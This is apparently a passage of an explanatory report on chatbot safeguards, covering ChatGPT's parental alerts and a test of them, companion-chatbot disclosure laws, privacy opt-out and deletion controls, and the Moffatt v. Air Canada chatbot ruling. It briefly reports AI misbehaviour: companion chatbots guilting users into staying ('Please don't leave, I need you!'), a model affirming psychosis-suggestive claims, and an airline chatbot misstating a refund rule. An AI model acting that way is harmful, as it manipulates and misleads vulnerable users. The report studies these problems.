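OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes the controls parents get when their account is linked to their teenager's. Alerts and a filter for sensitive content are on by default. Quiet hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, are off until the parent sets them. Parents cannot read conversations, but they may receive an alert if trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern or possible signs of disordered eating, or if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations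 about violence. The alert briefly describes the type of concern but does not include a transcript. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts, and OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does.

OpenAI's page has no figures on how many families have linked accounts. That number limits how many families the alerts can reach, because parents who have not linked an account receive none, however well the detection works. At launch, OpenAI said it was also working out when to contact emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

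An independent test in 2026 found that the alerts often failed to arrive. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts that testers tried before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August. The institute belongs to the non-profit Common Sense Media and takes some funding from makers of technology it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence. On more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no alert came. Some of these conversations lasted an hour, reports Fowler (2026), writing as part of the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe*.

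The institute did receive alerts for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. It infers that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on the severity of what a teenager writes. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

One conversation contains many prompts, and not every prompt calls for an alert, so two alerts for 450 prompts is not a failure rate. The lack of alerts on the twelve new accounts is more informative. If each account had an even chance of triggering an alert, independently of the others, all twelve would fail to do so only about once in 4,000 times. However, the failures may have shared a cause. According to OpenAI's help page, alerts can take up to a few hours to become active after accounts are linked,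 which could explain the result if the testers began immediately. Even then, a parent who linked accounts because of an urgent worry would get no alerts during the delay, when they most wanted them.

The institute also found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals warranted in the teen test conversations. The 99.7% that Nepal and colleagues measured came from a different test. Their simulated users opened with a plain statement about suicide or wanting to die, while the institute tested several mental health conditions on teen accounts in the product itself. Chatbots may respond reliably to a plain statement and much less reliably to other signs of trouble.

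The institute worries that the controls will give parents false confidence. A parent who has linked accounts and hears nothing may conclude that nothing is wrong, which would be over-reliance on the alert system. OpenAI warns parents on its help page that notifications "may not identify every concern", but a parent has to remember this standing disclaimer on days when no alert arrives. The institute tested accounts, not parents, so it did not measure how many would make this mistake.

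### Trusted contacts for adults

Since May 2026, adults have been able to name one person for ChatGPT to notify if the user appears to be at serious risk of suicide. The user chooses the contact in the settings, and the contact has a week to accept. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if automated systems flag a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained reviewers then read the conversation, which OpenAI aims to complete in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up and encouraging them to check in, without details of the chat.

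Unlike a helpline message, this feature lets people choose, while they are well, whom they would want to hear from. It may also suit people who find it hard to ask for help, since the contact gets in touch first. But people who fear being a burden may never name a contact, and the feature can't help anyone who hasn't named one before a crisis. The only evidence so far is OpenAI's own statements, which describe how the feature should work but not how many adults have named a contact, how often reviewers send a message, or whether the contacts then get in touch.

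## Legally required reminders that a chatbot is not human

Companion chatbots, such as those on Replika and Character.AI, act as a friend, partner or confidant over weeks or months of conversation. New York, California and the European Union now require companies to tell at least some users that they are talking to software. The table is based on the enacted texts: the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, and the European Commission's *Article 50*, which reproduces that article of the EU's AI Act.

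| | New York | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must receive a notice | Every user of an AI companion | Users of a companion chatbot that a reasonable person would mistake for a human, and all users the operator knows are minors | Anyone dealing directly with an AI system, unless its nature is obvious |
| Message | The user is not communicating with a human | The chatbot is artificial and not human; minors must also get a prompt to take a break | The user is interacting with an AI system |
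| Timing | At the start (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours | No set time for adults; at least every three hours for minors | No later than the first interaction |

All three requirements are in force. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025, according to the governor's announcement, reprinted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* gives 1 January 2026 as California's start date, and the EU duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from an operator that breaks the rule, but users cannot sue. Californians can sue if a violation injures them.

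Article 50 doesn't require a reminder every three hours, but the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) come close to such a rule for AI companions. The Commission expects a single prominent notice to be enough in most cases, but considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary for children, people in distress and users who may become attached to an AI companion. It also wants notices to be proportionate, so that people don't get used to them and stop noticing.

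A heavy user may still see very few reminders. Someone in New York who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours and fifty minutes in the morning and again at night could see only the first notice of the day, though Section 1702 does not specify how long a pause must be to end an interaction. In California, a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult might see no reminder at all, because the requirement applies only if the operator knows that the user is a minor.

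### People who know and are attached anyway

An opening notice is clearly useful when people may not know they are dealing with a machine, such as when an AI agent phones a restaurant to book a table. Repeating the notice to people who chose to open a companion app assumes that they grow attached because they forget what the chatbot is, and that a reminder will correct this. State senator Kristen Gonzalez said New York's rules would protect vulnerable users from "the risks of digital companionship", according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*.

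In an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, the American researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute the assumption that reminders weaken people's attachment to chatbots. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their argument that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions aren't human and become strongly attached anyway. Knowing this may even encourage attachment. People confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't tease them or turn the whole school against them, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. A reminder could therefore strengthen their attachment.

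The claim that users already know a chatbot is not human has the most support. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American adults who had felt empathy from a chatbot. Almost all believed that AI did not share their feelings or care about them as a person would. Yet almost all said they told chatbots more when the replies seemed empathic, because they valued being understood and getting useful advice. Similarly, in the persuasion experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, people who believed that an AI had written a message were as persuaded by it as anyone else.

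The idea that a reminder would make people confide more is an inference, because nobody in the interviews saw one. The belief that AI doesn't care had mixed effects on participants' willingness to disclose, so a reminder might make some users more open and others more guarded.

People who can state a fact when an interviewer asks may also not keep it in mind during a long conversation. One person told The State News (2026) that they became immersed in a chat until it felt authentic, though they knew all along that the chatbot wasn't human. If this is common, lawmakers could be right that people lose sight of the fact even though they would never deny it.

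Two studies offer indirect evidence on whether these reminders matter. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to Replika or played word games each day, and seeing the chatbot as humanlike appeared to shape its social effects. That supports reminders if they make a chatbot seem less human. But the researchers assigned only the activity, so people who saw Replika as humanlike may also have differed in other ways, such as wanting company more. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) reports two large experiments in which a more humanlike design made people attribute human qualities to a chatbot. The effects on engagement and trust were mixed, so making a chatbot seem less human might not reliably reduce either. The conversations in these experiments avoided sensitive subjects,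 where attachment is most likely to form.

### When a reminder might hurt

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that a reminder could make isolated people feel more alone. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant who felt there was no one else reflected while confiding in a chatbot, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI". *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) analysed the mental health harms of emotional dependence on Replika. These studies establish that attachment and distress can occur together, but not that a reminder adds to the distress. The participant in the 2026 study was evidently sad about this without being reminded.

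The claim that reminders are useless is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are harmful. If users keep in mind throughout that the chatbot is not human, a reminder tells them nothing new and should have little effect, good or bad. If a reminder upsets them, it has probably broken their immersion, which is what lawmakers want it to do. Both claims could be true if the interruption is painful but leaves users as attached as before, though this is only a prediction.

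Their most serious concern has the least evidence behind it. Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, that reminding isolated people that their only companion is out of reach in this reality may increase the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, because they may wish to join it. UW-Milwaukee quotes Campos-Castillo as saying that such a wish appeared in the final message of a young person who died by suicide. The message shows that a user in crisis can think this way, but not that a reminder prompted or strengthened the thought, and Campos-Castillo does not claim that one did. The concern is a good reason to design and test reminders cautiously, but nobody yet knows how often, if ever, a reminder would have this effect. In addition to reminders, New York and California require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

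The risk of distress may depend heavily on the notice's wording. As introduced, the New York State Assembly's bill *An act to amend the general business law* (2025) prescribed a script in bold capitals of at least 16-point type, which included the sentence "It is unable to feel human emotion". The enacted rule has no script, so an operator could comply with something as mild as "You're chatting with an AI, not a person." Campos-Castillo attributes the sentence about emotion to the law, so part of the criticism concerns a harsher notice than New York requires.

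Proposals also differ on when to show a reminder. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companion* suggests that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder could do the most harm when someone is seeking support for loneliness, and less in lighter conversations. The European Commission lists emotional distress among the situations that call for reminders, which is closer to the first view. Users may form attachments in the same conversations where a reminder could do the most harm, so neither approach is obviously safer.

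### Whom a reminder might help

Much of the argument against reminders concerns people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, and it may not apply to children. Cao and colleagues interviewed only adults, and a young child may be much less sure what a talking character is. For older children, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' over-reliance on companion chatbots, recommends warm replies that are still honest about the chatbot not being human. It also advises designers to let conversations end naturally and not to imply that the chatbot has needs the user must meet.

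Telling users that a chatbot is not human does not stop it from pressuring them to keep talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 1,161 people to different replies when they said goodbye to a companion, including "Please don't leave, I need you!" An operator could send a message like that and still meet New York's notification rule. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use, and to send the three-hourly reminder to all users. The final law omits the first requirement and limits the reminder to minors.

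People who are losing touch with reality might also benefit. Cao and colleagues cite a test of 38 models in which the now outdated GPT-4o affirmed claims suggestive of psychosis 68% of the time. A notice from outside the conversation would at least not affirm such claims. However, saying that a chatbot is "not a human" doesn't contradict the belief that it is conscious or in love with the user. The sentence that New York dropped would contradict that belief, but also seems the most likely to distress a lonely user.

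There is a case for interrupting long sessions even when users remember that the chatbot is not human. In *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026), a study of smartphone use, many participants said they would decide whether to stop mainly by how long the session had lasted. They may have judged that badly, and one was startled to see a chart of the time spent. The study did not involve companion chatbots, and some participants were content with their long sessions. Still, it suggests that "You have been chatting for three hours" might be more useful than a reminder that the chatbot is not human. California's prompt to take a break is closer to such a message than New York's notice, but neither law requires the operator to show the elapsed time.

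### A trial of the required notices

No published trial appears to have tested the notices that New York and California require, or measured their effects on attachment, disclosure or time spent. California's SB 243 won't produce that data. From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they have issued, but the law limits the reports to a short list of items that doesn't include reminders. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in American states.

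*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people. A trial of the reminders could use a similar design but would need much heavier users. Participants sent just over 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day, so few are likely to have chatted for three hours at a stretch. If only one participant in five ever reached the reminder, its average effect across the group would be a fifth of what it would be if everyone reached it, and detecting it would take 25 times as many people. Researchers could avoid this problem by recruiting regular users of companion chatbots and randomising each one the first time a session reached three hours.

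Each person would then stay in one of four groups for, say, two months:

| | No prompt to take a break | Prompt to take a break, with time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| **No statement** | Opening notice only | Break prompt |
| **"You are not talking to a human"** | New York's notice | Close to California's notice for minors |

The design would separate the effect of the interruption from the effect of the statement. An operator could probably run it with adults in California, where the reminder every three hours is required only for minors, but not in New York, where the conditions in the top row would be illegal.

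The main behavioural measures would be how long people kept chatting after the three-hour point and how much they used the companion over the following weeks. With users' consent, researchers could also code how much private information the messages contained. To measure attachment, they could adapt the weekly ratings in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), in which participants rated statements such as "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" from 0 to 100. They would also need to collect ratings of loneliness and distress, and report results separately for people who were lonely at the start.

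If ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, a study would need about 565 people who saw the statement and 565 who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. The study could test the break prompt on the same 1,130 people, provided that neither message changed the effect of the other. It would need considerably more people to test whether lonely users reacted differently.

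For safety, the researchers would have to exclude people at current risk of suicide, have clinicians follow up with anyone whose distress rose, and let an independent board stop the trial. Because of that exclusion, the trial could not measure the rarest and most serious harm that Campos-Castillo fears. It could show whether the statement that the chatbot is not human has any effect beyond that of a plain prompt to take a break. If the prompt shortened sessions and the statement added only distress, lawmakers could keep the prompt and drop the repeated statement for adults.

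## Opt-out and deletion controls in AI assistants

A privacy setting lets users change what the company does with their conversations, while a notice only tells them about a limit. The setting protects only people who find and use it, and they also need to know what it doesn't change.

### Which controls companies offer

For *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues audited 30 AI products from 18 companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. In October 2026, they collected each product's privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation, and listed every control that lets someone stop or limit a use of their data. The totals in the table vary because some controls don't apply to every product.

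| Control | Products that document it |
|---|---|
| Delete data | 27 of 30 |
| Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 |
| Turn off or limit memory (details carried over between chats) | 18 of 28 |
| Control public sharing of chats | 7 of 30 |
| Opt out of review by human staff | 6 of 30 |

These figures cover only what companies document, and the researchers did not test whether any control works as described. They may also have missed controls that appear only after a user logs in or in business contracts. The 11 products without a documented training opt-out don't necessarily train on everyone's conversations. The sample includes services for businesses and software developers, and OpenAI, for example, does not train on data from such services by default.

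Every major provider now trains on consumer chats by default, according to *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, an article by the legal scholar Christakis summarising a comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Anthropic was the last to switch. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of six developers' policies, found that the company trained on chats only with the user's explicit permission until September 2025. It also found that OpenAI and Microsoft offered ways to opt out, while Google's and Meta's policies gave no clear way to do so.

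Users often can't find out what will happen if they do nothing. Kochar and colleagues found a stated default for only 40% of the settings and actions they identified. The names of some controls may also mislead people. Claude's "incognito" chats remain on company servers for 30 days, Gemini's "temporary" chats for 72 hours and Perplexity's "incognito" threads for 24 hours.

### Turning off training in ChatGPT

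OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, a help page, gives the steps for opting out as of November 2026. On the website, a signed-in user would:

1. Open the account menu and select "Settings".
2. Select "Data controls".
3. Select "Improve the model for everyone", turn it off and select "Done".

In the phone app, users reach the settings through the profile icon in the sidebar. Their choice applies to the account on every device. People who use ChatGPT without signing in have to choose separately, and that choice applies only to the browser they are using.

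This takes less than a minute for anyone who knows where to look. But the label doesn't include any reference to privacy, training or the user's conversations, so a person scanning the menu for those words could easily miss it.

The switch also covers less than a user might expect. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that opting out applies to new conversations. Separate controls cover voice chats and the additional material that OpenAI can collect from Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI may train on content from sessions under a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work even when the switch is off.

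The exception ordinary users are most likely to trigger unknowingly is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside each answer. If someone who has opted out rates a single reply, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training. For example, if a user describes an illness, asks for suitable recipes and gives one a thumbs-down for containing mushrooms, the description of the illness also becomes available for training. Christakis found that at least two of the five providers let a rating override the opt-out without warning the user.

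Opting out can also take away a feature that users value. ChatGPT keeps a user's chat history after the user opts out, but Gemini generally stops saving chats when the user turns off the equivalent setting, "Keep Activity". A Gemini user who leaves it on may know exactly what it does and want to be able to return to past chats.

### How many people use the controls

The most direct figures come from a 2025 paper in *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 British adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. To avoid attracting people with a special interest in privacy, they did not mention the subject when recruiting. (One of the five authors works at Google.)

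| | Knew about the control | Had used it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting chat history | 49% | 31% |
| Opting out of training | 29% | 7% |

The 7% is 15 people, so the true share among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, the company's default would apply to nearly nine in ten users.

Lack of awareness explains only part of this. If everyone who had used a control knew about it beforehand, about 63% of those who knew they could delete chats had done so, but only about 25% of those who knew about the training opt-out had used it. Telling every user about the opt-out might therefore raise its use to about a quarter. That estimate is probably too high, because people who already know about privacy settings are likely to care more about them.

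Many users also see little reason to opt out. Malki and colleagues described ten situations, such as a data leak or a chatbot tricking someone into revealing bank details, and asked people how concerning each was. Training AI on a user's chats worried people least, with 74% slightly concerned or not concerned at all. About three-quarters had already heard that companies might do this.

By contrast, in DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and 58% were uncomfortable with this use. DuckDuckGo has a commercial interest in such results because it promotes its own rival chatbot as private, and its article ends by recommending that chatbot.

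The two surveys don't necessarily contradict each other. DuckDuckGo's sample included people who don't use AI, who have less reason to know how chatbots work. Its attitude questions were about people's own conversations, whereas Malki and colleagues asked about "a user's chat history". People may object more when the data is theirs.

More people say they would use privacy controls than report having used them. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, in *From Awareness to Practice* (2026), surveyed 267 American chatbot users, whom they recruited through social media, friends and colleagues. They report that 41% were likely or very likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation. This figure is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about its response scale. The methods section describes a scale from 1 ("very likely") to 5 ("very unlikely"), but the reported average of 3.19 fits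 the reported percentages only if 5 means "very likely". If the scale in the methods section is correct and the researchers mislabelled the results, the share who were likely or very likely to do so would be 29%.

In the survey by Kwesi and colleagues, all 354 participants used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each saw descriptions of four of nine privacy and security controls. Of those shown the option to delete a conversation, 46% said they had used it in emotional conversations, compared with 14% of those shown the training opt-out. The opt-out figure is twice the British rate, but these participants were American, answered a different question and had unusually private information to protect. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, likewise found only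 a few had engaged with the training settings.

All these figures depend on people remembering what they did and knowing which setting they changed. OpenAI could count how many accounts have the switch off, but its help pages don't give the number.

### What happened when a panel showed people the controls

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes a small experiment that recorded behaviour directly. Ten computing students at an American university used a replica of ChatGPT's interface, built by the researchers, to summarise emails, search contracts and draft messages. The documents they worked with contained invented names, addresses, social security numbers and other personal details. The researchers told the students only afterwards that the study was about privacy.

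Each student attended two sessions, one to four days apart. In the first, the chatbot worked as usual, with the training and memory settings behind the profile icon. In the second, a panel appeared whenever a student pressed "send" on a message containing certain kinds of personal information. It listed the details it had found, offered to remove, disguise or generalise them, and provided shortcuts to the two settings. The student could ignore it and send the message unchanged.

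| | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the training or memory settings | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Changed at least one of them | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Used the panel to disguise or remove details | – | 8 of 10 |

In the first session, eight students showed no sign of thinking about privacy and shared most of the personal details in their documents. One left out a few details at first but later stopped, and another barely used the chatbot. In the second session, four students began removing some details themselves before sending their messages.

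The participants were computing students, most of whom used ChatGPT daily, so a lack of technical skill is unlikely to explain why none of them opened the settings in the first session. They were concentrating on the task. Unlike a settings menu or a standing disclaimer, the panel appeared just as they were about to disclose something.

The experiment can't show how large the panel's effect was. Every student used the ordinary chatbot first, so some may have become more careful in the second session through practice or because they had guessed the purpose. Only ten students took part, and the personal details were not their own. Over months of use, people might also learn to dismiss the panel, as the students in the app-store experiment became less responsive to permission warnings.

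The panel also seems to have narrowed what students looked for. The researchers had designed it not to flag some sensitive details, such as bank account numbers and insurance IDs. Four students noticed such details or suspected that the panel had missed something, but did nothing. Only one searched for unflagged information and removed it. People treated a partial check as a complete one, which resembles over-reliance on a chatbot's answers.

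When shown the training switch, four students opted out and five kept the default. One of the five first said "I would opt out of this", then read a description modelled on ChatGPT's own and decided to keep sharing. The researchers don't report what changed the student's mind, but the wording beside a switch could matter as much as its position in the menu.

### Why the training opt-out made people feel less protected than deletion did

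Kwesi and colleagues asked participants to imagine a new chatbot with one particular control, and to rate how the control would change their willingness to use the chatbot and how protected they felt. The table compares some of the controls with deleting a conversation, using odds ratios for a higher rating. An asterisk marks a significant difference from deletion.

| Control | Feeling protected | Willingness to use |
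|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the account and its data | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Require a second form of identification to log in | 1.05 | 0.40* |
| Choose whether chats are private or public | 0.45* | 0.42* |
| Process chats on the user's own device | 0.35* | 0.25* |
| Opt out of training | 0.25* | 0.31* |

To see how large an effect an odds ratio of 0.25 is, suppose 70% of people (an invented figure) said deletion would make them feel more protected. The odds would be 0.70 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 2.33. A quarter of that is 0.58, which means about 37% of people would say the same about the training opt-out.

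The opt-out ranked last for protection partly because it showed people who had never thought about training that the company may train on their conversations. Learning this may worry them more than the option to refuse reassures them. That reaction is reasonable, but it gives companies a bad incentive, because a company that trains on everything without saying so could make users feel safer than one that offers a prominent opt-out.

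Kwesi and colleagues go further and say the opt-out decreases perceived protection. Their statistical analysis doesn't establish that, because it compares each control with deletion, not with having no control. People might have felt slightly safer with the opt-out than without it and still rated it lowest.

Participants' comments suggest why the opt-out failed to reassure them. Some did not know whether their conversations would train only their own chatbot or everyone's. Others feared that their words would appear in strangers' chats even if they opted out. Twenty-four understood the control but objected to giving a company valuable data for free, and the opt-out reminded them that they were doing so.

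People found on-device processing even more confusing. The AI runs on the user's own phone or computer, so conversations need not go to the company's servers. One participant thought it was for continuing a chat on another device, another thought it made the chatbot faster, and a third thought it controlled whether the AI could use knowledge from the cloud. The researchers had excluded anyone who got two or more multiple-choice questions about the controls wrong, so confusion may be more common among ordinary users than in this sample.

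The survey by Malki and colleagues shows how common one particular misunderstanding is. They showed people a mock-up of a training switch and asked what turning it off would do:

- 54% correctly answered that the company would stop using their data for training in future, but that patterns the model had already learned would remain.
- 36% thought that the model would also lose what it had learned from them.
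- 10% thought that the company would carry on training on their data.

The second group may wait too long to opt out. Someone who believes that opting out works retroactively can confide in a chatbot for a year and expect to undo the consequences later. But the switch covers only new conversations, so opting out protects a secret only if the user does so before typing it. People in the third group have no reason to look for the switch if they think it does nothing.

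### When sharing a chat meant publishing it

In two incidents in 2025, people used sharing controls without understanding who could see their conversations. ChatGPT let users create a link to a copy of a conversation, and a checkbox allowed search engines to list that copy. That summer, thousands of these conversations appeared in Google search results, some with names and intimate details. OpenAI then removed the checkbox. Around the same time, Meta's AI app had a public feed where users could post their exchanges. Journalists found posts there about medical, legal and family matters, apparently from people who didn't realise that strangers could read them.

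At both companies, chats became public only after users took two steps, either creating a link and ticking a box or pressing one button to share and another to post. But "share" can mean sending a chat to one friend, letting anyone with the link read it, or letting anyone find it through a search engine. A person who wants to show her sister some travel advice has the first meaning in mind. If she ticks a box that makes the chat "discoverable", she has technically consented, but she may not have pictured a stranger searching for her name.

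The number of people who misunderstood is unknown. Some presumably meant to publish their chats, and a count of embarrassing posts doesn't show how many users read the same screen correctly and kept theirs private. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues cite earlier reports, from 2023, that private conversations with Bard, as Gemini was then called, had appeared in Google's search results because of a similar sharing feature.

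Kwesi and colleagues collected their data after both 2025 incidents had begun to make news. Thirty-five participants feared exposing themselves by accident, through a wrong click or a technical fault. One would have preferred a chatbot with no sharing feature, which makes sense for someone who never shares chats, because the feature brings them only risk. A user who makes a mistake with a training opt-out, by contrast, will probably never find out.

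### What deletion removes

People use "delete" for several different outcomes. The table shows what each would involve in ChatGPT, based on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its other help pages.

| What a user may want | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hide a chat | Archiving removes it from the sidebar. OpenAI still stores it and can still train on it if the training switch is on. |
| Erase a chat | Deleting removes it from the account at once. OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. |
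| Erase every copy | OpenAI may keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, or if it had already removed identifying details and separated the chat from the account. |
| Make a model forget it | Deleting the chat does not remove what a model has already learned from it. |

Legal obligations can override deletion for many users at once. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, describes a court order in a lawsuit by The New York Times that required OpenAI to preserve user data indefinitely. While the order applied, chats that users deleted disappeared from their view, but OpenAI still had to keep them. The order has since ended, according to *Mass Delete Your ChatGPT Chats*, a guide by the software company Redact. But users could not have predicted the order when they typed their messages, and another court could issue a similar one.

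Removing a chat from a trained model is more a technical problem than a legal one. Training slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and each text affects many of them, so there is no separate record to erase. Researchers are developing methods of "machine unlearning", but Malki and colleagues found no widespread industrial use of them for language models. The reliable method is to train a new model from scratch without the deleted text, which is far too expensive to do for each request.

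Malki and colleagues asked people when, if ever, various things would happen after they deleted their chat history. Three-quarters (76%) thought that permanent deletion would be immediate, though in ChatGPT it can take 30 days. On whether the model would lose the patterns it had learned from their chats, people were split almost evenly:

| When the model would lose the patterns | Share of people |
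|---|---|
| Immediately | 32% |
| Within days | 11% |
| Within weeks, months or years | 9% |
| Never | 47% |

The researchers rightly treat the expectation of quick removal as a mistake, but "never" isn't quite right either. Companies regularly replace their models, and a new model would not learn from a chat that was no longer in the training data. But users can't tell when that has happened, or whether a version of the chat without their name is still in the data.

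In the study of women seeking reproductive health information, some participants thought they could erase their data by sending the chatbot a message such as "Delete". A chatbot could reply to that message while the conversation stayed on the company's servers.

Deleting the messages that reveal a personal detail may not remove it from a conversation. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a paper on chatbots that remember past conversations, gives an example in which a user reveals their location in the first two messages. If the user deletes those messages, a reader could still work out the location from clues in two later ones. The user would need to find and delete every reply that depended on the original detail, or delete the whole chat.

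### Doubting a control and confiding anyway

Deletion was among the most popular controls in the study by Kwesi and colleagues, but many participants did not fully trust it. 34% doubted that the controls in general would work as promised, and 17% thought no control could give meaningful protection. One participant compared deleting a chat to deleting a Facebook account, since the company might still have a copy.

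Such doubts are partly justified. OpenAI commits to erasing most deleted chats within 30 days, so a person who thinks deletion is only for show is probably too pessimistic. But there are exceptions, and users can't inspect the servers. Kwesi and colleagues recommend showing users what data exists before and after they delete something. That would help people who misunderstand the control, but people who distrust the company would also have to trust what it shows them.

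In this study, doubts about privacy controls apparently didn't make people more guarded with chatbots. About a third of participants (116 of 354) said that the controls, particularly deletion, would let them be more open or honest, and 121 expressed doubt that the controls work. Forty people held both views, which is about the number expected if the views were unrelated (116 × 121 ÷ 354 ≈ 40). People who doubted the controls were therefore just as likely as everyone else to say that they would confide more because of them.

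These comments were about imagined chatbots, and people may behave differently when they are distressed. But if controls did lead people to confide more, users could end up with less privacy than before. Someone might tell a chatbot about a crime or an affair only because they can delete the chat, then forget to delete it or do so after it has become part of a training set. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research on this "control paradox", in which people disclose more when they have more control over their data. The risk is greater for users who wrongly believe that medical confidentiality covers their chats.

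Two students in the simulated ChatGPT experiment treated one protection as a reason to do without another. One opted out of training and turned off memory, then stopped using the panel to disguise personal details, reasoning that the company would lose a lot of money if it broke its promise not to train on them. The other had already removed most of the sensitive details, so saw no harm in leaving training on. The second student's choice was safer, because details that never leave the user's computer can't be stored, leaked or handed to a court. With a real chatbot, the first student's opt-out would have prevented only training, and the company would still have received every name and number in the later messages.

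## Telling an assistant from the institution it speaks for

In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer for wrong information from the chatbot on the airline's website (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of their ticket being issued. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt kept a screenshot, bought full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused. A representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words",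 but pointed to the link.

Moffatt had also phoned the airline that day and learned that each flight would cost about $380 at the reduced rate. There was no evidence that the call covered the rule on late applications, which the chatbot had got wrong, so Moffatt apparently checked only the price. The ruling does not record whether Moffatt opened the link.

To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline had a duty to take care, that it had carelessly given inaccurate information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on this information and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot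 was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The award was $812.02, including interest and fees. (It should probably have been $10 more, because the two tickets add up to $1,640.36 and the tribunal used $1,630.36.)

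Blanchard and colleagues cite the case as a sign that disclosure gives organisations limited legal protection. The case supports a narrower point, that correct information on another page may not protect an organisation. The ruling doesn't mention any disclaimer on the chatbot, so it doesn't settle whether a notice that the chatbot could make mistakes would have made Moffatt's reliance unreasonable. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used a language model.

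Moffatt correctly believed that the chatbot spoke for the airline, and his only mistake was thinking its answer was correct. Other users misunderstand whom an assistant speaks for or what duties it has towards them.

### An official source that can be wrong

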